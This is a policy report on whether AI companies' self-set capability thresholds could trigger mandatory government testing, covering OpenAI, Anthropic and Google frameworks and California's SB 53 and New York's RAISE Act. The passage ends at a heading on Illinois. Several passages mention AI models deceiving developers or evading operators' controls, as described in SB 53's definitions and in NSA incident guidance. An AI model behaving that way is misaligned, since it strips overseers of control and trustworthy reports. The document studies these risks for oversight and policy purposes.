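# Company-set capability thresholds as triggers for mandatory government testing of AI models

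## What capability thresholds, triggers and external testing are

A capability threshold is a level of ability, described in advance, at which an AI company says it will take stronger precautions with a model. Many leading AI companies publish thresholds for abilities such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and decide for themselves when a model has reached one. A law could also require a company that decides a model has reached a threshold to let a government body test the model before its release.

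OpenAI's release of its model Astra in September 2026 is an example. On 7 August the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level on its own scale, in the unfinished model. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it designated Astra its first Critical model, able to find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra two days later, along with a *Safety overview* (2026). No US federal law required a company that made such an announcement to give the model to government testers before release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that Astra had gone through a voluntary White House review and that officials had asked for no changes to its safety measures, according to Yeni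 Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*.

The companies discussed here are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define the frontier as performance no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general benchmarks. They concede that this leaves out narrow systems, which may be dangerous in one field but score poorly overall.

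A safety framework is a frontier developer's published policy on severe risks. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, finds that these policies share two components. The company defines in advance the capability levels at which continuing without extra protection would be too dangerous. It then commits to add that protection when a model reaches one of those levels, or to stop scaling and deployment if the protection falls short.

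A company usually chooses a threshold by starting from a threat model, which describes a plausible way an AI model could lead to a catastrophe. For example, a person with basic scientific training might use a chatbot's advice to make a working pathogen. The company works out what the AI model would have to be able to do for this to happen, and sets the threshold at that level of capability. The three most common threats, according to the evaluation organisation METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

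Safeguards are the protections a company adds. Some protect the model's weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, against theft. Others limit what users can do with the model, through refusals, monitoring or restricted access. When Astra's safeguards flag an action, OpenAI may ask a ChatGPT user to review it, but if software is calling the model directly, the task stops. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

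A pause is a temporary stop in training, internal use or release while safeguards catch up. If a company only holds back a release, its staff can still use and train the model. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks it surveyed and conditions for halting development in eight. A company can also pause before training begins. Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next advanced model from November 2026 to January to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

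METR proposed policies of this kind in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. They agreed to publish by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company could define its thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people would use the model, and could decide how high to set them. Governments at Seoul said they also intended to identify thresholds. By December 2025 there were twenty signatories, and twelve companies had published a framework. Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds, while those from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA did not.

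### Compute, revenue, risk and capability

Capability is one of the quantities a rule can use to identify the models that need attention. Lawmakers have so far mostly preferred others, which are easier to measure.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The US executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set reporting duties at 10^26. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, note that developers can measure compute easily and forecast it before training starts, so everybody knows early which models fall under the rule. But compute is a very rough guide to what the finished model can do. Brundage and colleagues point out that early rules looked at pre-training, the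 first long phase of learning, whereas developers now get much of their improvement from reinforcement learning afterwards and from letting a model compute for longer when it answers. A model can therefore become considerably more capable without any increase in its pre-training compute.

Revenue is even easier to check. SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, reserves its fuller duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This threshold spares small firms, but it measures the company rather than the model, so it can miss a dangerous model from a small developer while covering a large developer's harmless one. A spending threshold can similarly miss a capable model that cost little to train. Pistillo cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported a training cost of $5.576 million for DeepSeek-V3, a model that purportedly beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet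 on several benchmarks.

A risk threshold limits harm directly by stating how likely and how severe it may be. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest limiting the *increase* in risk. Under such a rule, access to a model would be allowed to raise the probability that cybercriminals cause at least X dollars of damage by no more than Y percentage points. The public has reason to care about this increase, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably. A fixed limit also gives a company a motive to produce low estimates.

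Capability thresholds are a compromise between thresholds based on compute and thresholds based on risk. Testers can examine what a model does more easily than they can estimate the probability of a disaster, and the results are more closely related to danger than a count of computing operations is. But capability thresholds are a poor measure of factors outside the model, such as how many people want to do harm, whether they can get access, and how well their targets have prepared. The same hacking ability, for example, is less dangerous once defenders have repaired their systems. Koessler and colleagues thought companies mostly asked whether a capability *could* lead to large-scale harm and gave too little attention to how likely that was, which can make a threshold stricter than the risk warrants.

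Critics cited by Pistillo say the thresholds are worded so loosely that reasonable people can read them differently. For example, OpenAI's first framework used the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" for help with chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has recommended that several observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has met a threshold. Some vagueness is workable when a company settles the doubtful cases itself, but not when a regulator or court has to enforce the same wording against the company.

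Koessler and colleagues would use the measures together, with compute as a first filter. For models above the compute threshold, somebody sets a tolerable level of risk, traces how a model might cause harm, and finds the capability at which the risk would exceed that level. That capability becomes the working threshold. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies start doing this themselves, but they consider regulators the most legitimate actors to decide how much risk is tolerable. A law that borrows a company's threshold therefore also adopts the company's judgment, stated or not, of how much risk other people should bear.

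### The five parts of a trigger

A threshold alone imposes no legal duty. It becomes a trigger when a rule makes a duty depend on it, and a rule of that sort has to settle five things:

1. **The text.** What level of capability, or of some other quantity, counts?
2. **The determination.** Who decides that a particular model has reached it?
3. **The evidence.** Which tests support the decision, on which version of the model, and what follows if the results are unclear?
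4. **The duty.** What must the company then do, or stop doing?
5. **The deadline.** By when must it act, and what may it do with the model in the meantime?

For Astra, OpenAI supplied all five. It wrote the text of the Critical level and determined whether Astra met it. Its evidence in August was a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, and it added more evaluations before September. The duty came from its own framework, which required it to strengthen safeguards during development and before release. The deadline depended on the release date, which OpenAI chose.

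Suppose a law had added government testing and left OpenAI's text unchanged. The American AI Security Act, a bill that two members of the House of Representatives introduced in November 2026, allows thirty days for a government evaluation, with a possible extension of thirty more, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. With a thirty-day evaluation, the same threshold would have delayed the model by different amounts depending on what evidence the law required to start the clock. Under a rule-out standard, a company treats a threshold as crossed when it cannot show that it has not been, so doubt would have started the thirty days on 7 August, and they would have ended on 6 September, three days after the actual release. If the law had required a positive finding, the thirty days would have begun on 1 September and ended on 1 October, four weeks after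 the actual release.

Under the EU's compute rule, legislators set the threshold. Because it is a number, deciding whether a model meets it is largely a matter of counting the computation used in training. The developer's duties then include evaluating the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the model secure. This leaves less room to dispute the evidence, but compute is a less direct measure of danger than capability.

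Any combination of thresholds, triggers and external tests will produce some errors. In discussing when a company should face an outside audit, Brundage and colleagues distinguish false positives, where a harmless model gets a burdensome examination, from false negatives, where a dangerous one gets too little. They suggest that regulators with technical knowledge could grant quick exemptions, which would reduce the burden of a cautious threshold. The regulator would need enough staff with that knowledge.

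### Who tests models before release

External testing means that people outside the company examine a model, and pre-release testing means that they do so before customers or the public can use it. Brundage and colleagues find that when developers give outside testers access to non-public information, the testers mostly measure capabilities, though they increasingly also measure propensities, such as a tendency to deceive. Some also attack the safeguards to see whether they hold.

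In the United States, the main civilian body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small division of the Commerce Department. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after an order for federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Its budget is $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's. By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

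The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and the security of government systems, has its own Super Intelligence Security Center. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes guidance the two bodies worked on together for incidents in which AI agents evade their operators' controls. The November bill would make the NSA the reviewer of new models. Its sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

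The UK AI Security Institute is the largest of the three specialised testing units for which figures are available. According to Brundage and colleagues, it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and publishes more about its methods and findings than other governments do. Among private testers, METR has between 21 and 50 people and Apollo Research has between 15 and 20. Dedicated safety evaluation probably employs a few hundred people in total.

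Companies have mostly given the government access to unreleased models voluntarily. Under President Biden, the leading US companies voluntarily promised to share details of their models with the new Commerce Department division. The Trump administration's framework for testing models' hacking abilities is also voluntary. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported it complete in August, but the White House had still not made it public in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). Bills that would require evaluation before release had not become law by late November, as the lawyer Jonathan Tam noted in *United States*.

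Testing by agreement has covered developers unevenly. Brundage and colleagues describe standing relationships between government institutes and both OpenAI and Anthropic, and more variable cooperation from Meta, Mistral and xAI. They also see a problem with independence, because the developer has much control over the terms of a test, and a tester that hopes for access to the next model has a reason to be lenient with the current one.

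New York started a state testing programme in November 2026, with more than 80 scientists and the use of a public-private computing centre. Without an agreement with companies, it can study only what they disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. Some pressure for mandatory testing now comes from within the industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked US lawmakers on 30 November to require tests of the most advanced models, run by government agencies or licensed third parties, according to InfoCom's report.

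## What company frameworks say happens when a threshold is crossed

In their written frameworks, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind mostly promise safeguards when a model crosses one of their thresholds. None of them promises to stop work in every case, and work may continue once the company itself considers the safeguards sufficient.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reached version 2 on 15 April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite the framework, but it is unclear whether the new edition has appeared, so the OpenAI rules described here are from version 2. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 on 17 April 2026.

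OpenAI tracks three categories of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It uses two threshold levels, High for models that significantly worsen existing routes to severe harm and Critical for models that open "a qualitatively new threat vector", as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels, which mark a risk of significant but not severe harm.

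Anthropic lists four thresholds alongside two sets of measures. It plans to take the first set regardless of what its competitors do. The second set is stricter, and Anthropic recommends it for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" it alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused by itself, the least careful developers might set the pace.

| | OpenAI, Version 2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Google, version 3.1 |
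|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyberattack** | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems unaided | No threshold | Help with high-impact attacks, causing "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| **Chemical and biological weapons** | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a dangerous new threat, or completes the production cycle unaided | Significant help to people with basic technical training; separately, replacing scarce experts in developing new weapons | Help to "low to medium resourced actors", causing additional harm at severe scale |
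| **Automated AI research** | A tracked category, "AI self-improvement" | Models could replace all research staff, or automation doubles the pace of progress | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", or models could replace any research team |
| **Who decides** | OpenAI; its Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "The appropriate governance function" |
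| **Evidence** | Tests meant to draw out the model's capabilities | Evaluations and a written risk analysis, with no fixed list of tests | Early warning evaluations, expert judgment and Google's own research pace |
| **What must follow** | Safeguards and security controls | Anthropic's planned protections, plus reporting | A risk assessment with a safety case, plus adequate security |
| **When** | High: safeguards before deployment. Critical: also during development | Protections maintained continuously; reports every three to six months | Before external release; for AI research, also before high-risk internal use |
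| **Does a crossing oblige a pause?** | Only while safeguards are insufficient | Only for automated research, in two competitive situations | Only while safeguards or security are inadequate |
| **Governments** | Access is not among the duties at High or Critical | No duty to give access | Google "aims" to share information if a serious risk remains |

### How the thresholds differ

The largest difference in subject matter is that Anthropic has no cyber threshold. If a law took its triggers from the three documents, the same hacking ability could trigger government testing of an OpenAI or Google model but not an Anthropic one. OpenAI's Critical level is largely a list of things a model can do, whereas Google's level depends on the harm expected from attackers who use the model, which makes it closer to a risk threshold.

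The companies' thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are more alike. OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's lower threshold both concern a person with basic scientific training who wants to make a known type of weapon. Both also have a higher threshold for new weapons. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, which would normally have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world experts. A model reaches the threshold if it can replace that expert in developing a weapon whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. Google's level also covers radiological and nuclear weapons.

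A model's "help" has to be measured against what people could do without it. OpenAI compares the model with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, and Google compares it with a world that has no generative AI. For new weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best models of 2023. Fixing the baseline in the past matters because, if a company compared each model only with the one before it, modest improvements could add up to a dangerous capability without any model crossing the threshold.

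The thresholds for automated research are harder to apply because they partly concern the speed of a whole research programme. Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI capabilities advance twice as fast as they otherwise would, probably because of automation.

Anthropic defines the doubling as two years' progress in one. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, the combined effect is like a ninefold increase in computing power. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a doubled rate means roughly an 81-fold gain in one year. Anthropic compares the pace both with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation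 must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration if it continues. In July Anthropic added that it would not count the threshold as met if AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes.

This threshold is crossed when Anthropic either observes the doubling or expects it. Google's acceleration level requires that a model "has been used" to speed up AI development and that progress has accelerated as a result, which a company can establish only after the model has been in use for some time. A duty to test before release would therefore often come too late if it depended on Google's wording. Under Anthropic's wording, the duty could depend on a forecast that outsiders find difficult to check.

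### Who decides, and on what evidence

At Anthropic, internal experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which covers the company's models together and appears every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with some oversight of the company. The board and the trust must approve the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already create much of the same risk.

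Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment, but may skip this for a low-risk release, such as one to a small group of trusted testers. It reassesses a later version only if that version has gained enough ability to undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. It mainly uses "early warning evaluations", which are tests built around particular threat scenarios. Google also sets alert thresholds slightly below its Critical Capability Levels, because a model could otherwise pass a level between two assessments. For automated research, it can use records of its own progress, reasoning that no outsider is likely to put much more effort into AI research than Google does.

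OpenAI derives its thresholds from threat models that its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves. The company designs its tests to detect when a model has reached those thresholds.

Neither Anthropic nor Google specifies in advance which test results would mean that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic considers it too early to give highly specific detail about the evaluations it will use to decide, and Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis. A company can therefore replace a test that has become too easy. But a government body checking a company's determination would have to judge the company's reasoning as a whole, because it could not rerun an agreed test and compare the scores.

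Anthropic thinks third parties should ultimately decide which developers must provide a risk analysis and whether the analysis is adequate, probably through national regulation that countries try to harmonise.

### Stopping work and safeguarding it

A threshold can stop work or set conditions for continuing it. Crossing a stopping threshold suspends training, internal use or release until somebody lifts the suspension. If a model crosses a safeguarding threshold, the company may continue as soon as it has the required protections, so a company that prepared early may lose no time.

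This difference matters for government testing because testers need days or weeks with a model before its release, and a safeguarding threshold does not guarantee them that time. A law that used such a threshold would have to add its own waiting period.

OpenAI's thresholds trigger safeguard requirements, which are stricter at the Critical level. When a model reaches High, OpenAI must have suitable security during development and must not deploy the model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It may keep training in the meantime. When a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. If it lacks them, it must stop development until they are in place.

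When a model reaches one of Google's misuse levels, such as the cyber level, Google may release it to outside customers only after finding the remaining risk acceptable. It must support that finding with a written safety case, an argument that outsiders could in principle assess. Google does not require this step for internal use or further development. At the automated-research levels, the requirement also covers "high-risk" internal uses, such as having the model build the company's security systems, but still not further development.

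Google makes continued development depend on how well it protects the model's weights. It measures this protection on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which grades security by how capable an attacker it could withstand. Google recommends a little more than level 2 for the cyber and weapons thresholds, level 3 for accelerated research and level 4 for fully automated research. It may proceed at a lower level if it judges the existing protection adequate. Crossing a threshold therefore obliges Google to pause development only if Google itself judges its security inadequate.

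Anthropic promises to delay work in only two situations. Both concern a "highly capable" model, by which it means one that crosses the automated-research threshold:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
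- **Every competitor is careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that all developers with comparable models, or about to have them, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It must then delay as needed until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic has not committed to delay if it is in a close race against companies whose protection is weak or unknown. Its reason for this exception is that a pause by one company would hurt that company most and achieve least in such a race, which is arguably true. The public might also particularly want an outside test then. If a model crosses either of the chemical and biological thresholds, Anthropic makes no commitment to delay in any competitive situation. It plans instead to maintain its current protections or better ones, including filters that block dangerous requests, and to extend them to more uses if a model can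 help develop new weapons.

A company can also declare that it has met a threshold without identifying a model that meets it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in a stock-market filing of 10 November 2026, said it had met the automated-research threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the threshold can concern a trend. But Anthropic's commitments to delay depend on its having a highly capable model or being about to develop one, and according to Zinner, the filing did not identify the future models. If a law had made this declaration a trigger for testing, it would also have needed a rule for deciding which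 model Anthropic had to submit.

For this threshold, Anthropic aims to log all critical activity in its AI development and have AI systems search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and an internal team better at defeating its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. A company can do all of this while continuing to train and release models.

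Companies can pause when no threshold requires it, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to do so. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future models. He recommended 60 to 90 days. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he also said that no safety incident prompted the company to postpone its next pre-training run. The two delay commitments did not require either measure, so a trigger based on Anthropic's written duty to pause would not have applied to them.

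### What outsiders and governments receive

None of the commitments attached to these thresholds requires a company to give a government an unreleased model. OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds require the company to put safeguards and security controls in place.

Google's framework comes closest to a duty to notify. If a model reaches a Critical Capability Level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google aims to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities where this would help safety. The information may include a description of the model, evaluation results and plans for reducing the risk, subject to confidentiality. This is much narrower than a testing trigger. If Google considers the risk mitigated, it has nothing to report under the clause, even though the model has crossed the threshold. The authorities would also receive only information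 about the model, with no promise that they could examine it themselves. Elsewhere Google says only that it may involve governments and other outsiders where appropriate.

Anthropic's arrangement for private reviewers is firmer, but it applies to the Risk Report. At least one outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the company's conclusions. The reviewer receives a nearly complete version, and Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice. The trust can also request a review in other cases.

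These reviewers can publish their disagreements, and they assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold what it did. METR reviewed the unredacted research section of the August 2026 report and, according to Zinner, concluded that the public version understated how much progress had accelerated. This is real scrutiny, but readers of a company's report still depend on the tests the company chose to run. Anthropic does not promise reviewers access to the model, and its 30-day period need not end before a release. Governments have no special role, although for new chemical and biological weapons Anthropic plans to send policymakers an account of the most worrying threats, with recommendations for detecting them early.

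OpenAI and Anthropic also keep their voluntary frameworks separate from the documents they write to comply with the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its published framework under California's law and a public summary of its EU safety framework. On releasing it in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation and said that the Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic addresses statutory definitions of catastrophic risk in separate compliance documents. A law that referred to "the company's thresholds" would have to specify which document it meant, and a company could keep its stricter commitments in the other one.

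### The other published frameworks

Safeguards are also more common than stopping conditions across the industry. In METR's December 2025 comparison, all twelve published frameworks included safeguards on deployment, and eleven included protection of model weights. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had conditions for halting both deployment and development. Naver, Amazon and xAI had conditions only for halting deployment, Magic and NVIDIA only for halting development, and Cohere had neither.

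METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's, both since replaced. Anthropic now firmly commits to delay only in the two competitive situations, so it might fall into a different category if the count were repeated today.

Meta has one of the plainest stopping rules. It will stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and it cannot reduce the risk. But a model reaches that threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which seems to exclude a model that offers only help already available elsewhere. Under Amazon's rule, the development team applies appropriate safeguards when evaluations demonstrate that a model has crossed a threshold. Because the rule refers to a demonstrated crossing, an inconclusive test might not trigger it. With Astra, by contrast, OpenAI acted while it was still unsure whether a threshold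 had been crossed.

Companies also use the same label for different capabilities. Microsoft grades models as low, medium, high or critical, and a model that gives an expert some help with a known weapon is medium. Its high level includes meaningful help with a known weapon for someone with a scientific education, which is close to OpenAI's High and Anthropic's lower threshold. But Microsoft's critical level includes a model that significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person to make a known weapon, while OpenAI reserves Critical for new threats or production without human intervention. A law that required testing at every company's "critical" level would apply different standards to different companies.

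Companies also differ in how they test. Seven of the twelve frameworks commit the company to elicitation, which means trying to draw out everything a model can do so that tests do not underestimate it. Magic and xAI set thresholds without this commitment, and both rely more on numerical benchmarks than most companies do. A benchmark score would be a clear legal trigger, but a company could keep its model's score below the threshold by putting little effort into testing.

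METR counts all twelve frameworks as having accountability measures. The category covers both internal oversight, such as by a board, and third-party oversight, so a company can qualify without giving a government access to any model.

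## Laws that rely on thresholds companies write themselves

A company that voluntarily publishes a safety framework can later ignore, rewrite or withdraw it, usually without breaking any law. A legislature can give such a framework legal weight in four ways, which are easier to explain using a more familiar document, such as a chemical plant's emergency plan.

The law can require the plant to have a plan. It can require the plant to publish it, so that neighbours and journalists can criticise it. It can require the plant to follow the plan, which lets the state fine the owner for breaking rules the owner wrote. Or it can impose a public duty when an event named in the plan occurs. For example, if the plan describes a certain gas pressure as dangerous, the law might require the plant to admit government inspectors whenever the pressure gets that high.

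Only the last of these would turn a company's capability threshold into a trigger for government testing. A duty to follow the framework could have the same effect if the framework committed the company to giving the government any model that crossed a threshold, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have made no such commitment.

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have laws that rely on frameworks of this kind. As of early December 2026, the California and EU laws are in force, but the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect.

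### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which avoids the main weakness of rules that count only pre-training operations. Only large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, have to write a framework.

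The company's framework must describe its approach to ten subjects. One is "defining and assessing thresholds" for judging "whether a frontier model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The thresholds may have several tiers. The company must also describe how it applies safeguards after those assessments, how it reviews the assessments and safeguards before deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and how it uses third parties to assess the risks.

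The legislature did not decide how high a threshold should be, how many a company needs or which tests show that a model has reached one. It did define catastrophic risk, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have caused the harm in one of three ways:

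- It gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carried out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evaded the control of its developer or user.

This definition is narrower than some company thresholds. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so that part of the definition doesn't cover a criminal who directs a model step by step. Google's cyber threshold covers this kind of help to attackers. SB 53 also excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form without a foundation model. The companies make a similar adjustment when they compare a model with a world without generative AI.

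A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days after a material change. The developer does not need anyone's approval for the change. It could therefore raise a threshold, release a model that would have crossed the old one, and publish the new framework three weeks later. It is unclear whether this would violate the law, because the legislature did not specify which version binds the company in the meantime.

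SB 53 requires the company to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework, and the state can seek a civil penalty if the company fails to follow it. Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026) lists a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. That maximum is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for even the smallest company in this class. Only the Attorney General can sue, and the law provides no express power to block a model's release.

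A company's threshold can therefore matter in court even though it does not trigger government testing. Suppose a company wrote in its California framework that it would not release a model above a certain capability level without particular safeguards, and then released one without them. The Attorney General could sue. But if the threshold were "significant help" to a novice, the state would first have to show that the model provided that much help, probably using tests that the company chose and ran.

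The duty also applies only to the framework that the company publishes under the law. A promise that OpenAI makes in its Preparedness Framework but not in its Frontier Governance Framework may therefore not be enforceable under SB 53. However, the law separately prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

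### What California learns about a model

A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. The report must include summaries of the developer's catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. A developer that used no third-party evaluators can apparently comply by saying so. The developer may publish the report on the day of release, which is too late for a state agency to examine the model first.

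The company also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. There are four types of incident:

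- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

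Crossing a capability threshold is not on this list, so OpenAI's August warning about Astra did not by itself require the company to report to California. The office might have learned more from the next summary on internal use, but that summary could have arrived after the model's release.

SB 53 contains something close to a self-set trigger, though for a duty to publish rather than for government testing. A developer must publish a new transparency report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of an existing model, and its framework must explain how it decides that a modification is large enough to require one. The company's own criterion thus helps determine when the duty begins, although a court could disagree with the company. Still, the law shows that a legislature can write a statute around a test that companies define.

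From January 2027, SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" that determine which companies it covers. The department must consider whether people outside a company can verify that a definition applies. The law provides for no similar review of the thresholds companies set themselves.

Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the basic approach in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53. They think lawmakers may entrench ineffective rules if they act too early and expose society to serious harm if they wait for better evidence. SB 53 lets companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own risk management, and requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check. They add that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation,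 and they treat how detailed companies' frameworks must be as an open question of implementation.

SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. Officials can read summaries, hear from whistleblowers and sue, but the law gives them no power to demand access to a model. The whistleblower provisions help somewhat, since employees who assess risks can tell the Attorney General if they have reasonable cause to believe that their company has broken the law. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that without a strong requirement for third-party verification, the state may enforce the law only in egregious cases. This seems right for disputes about thresholds, because it may be impossible to detect a violation without testing the model.

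### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely copies California's law. According to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, it uses the same language for the framework, including the part on thresholds. Large developers will again write and publish their own thresholds, and will have to follow them.

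A developer that revises its framework must publish the revision and justify the changes within 30 days, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. It must also publish a transparency report before deploying a new or substantially modified model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents.

After first passing the act, legislators amended it to bring it closer to SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says they replaced a compute-based definition of a large frontier developer with California's revenue test. They also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) welcomed the harmonisation as an alternative to a patchwork of state rules. Similar rules are convenient for developers, but any gap in California's treatment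 of thresholds now exists in New York too.

New York differs because it has a new state office with the authority to make rules, as Pozza and colleagues note. The office could ask for more precise frameworks without waiting for the legislature. A rule requiring companies to submit models for testing would be a much larger step, and developers would probably challenge it as going beyond the act.

New York's RAISE Act requires no independent audit and, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), has no whistleblower provisions. Companies' thresholds will be public, and New York's new testing programme will give the state people who can test models, but the act will not require a company that declares a threshold crossed to let them examine the model.

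### Illinois's SB 315 and its annual audit

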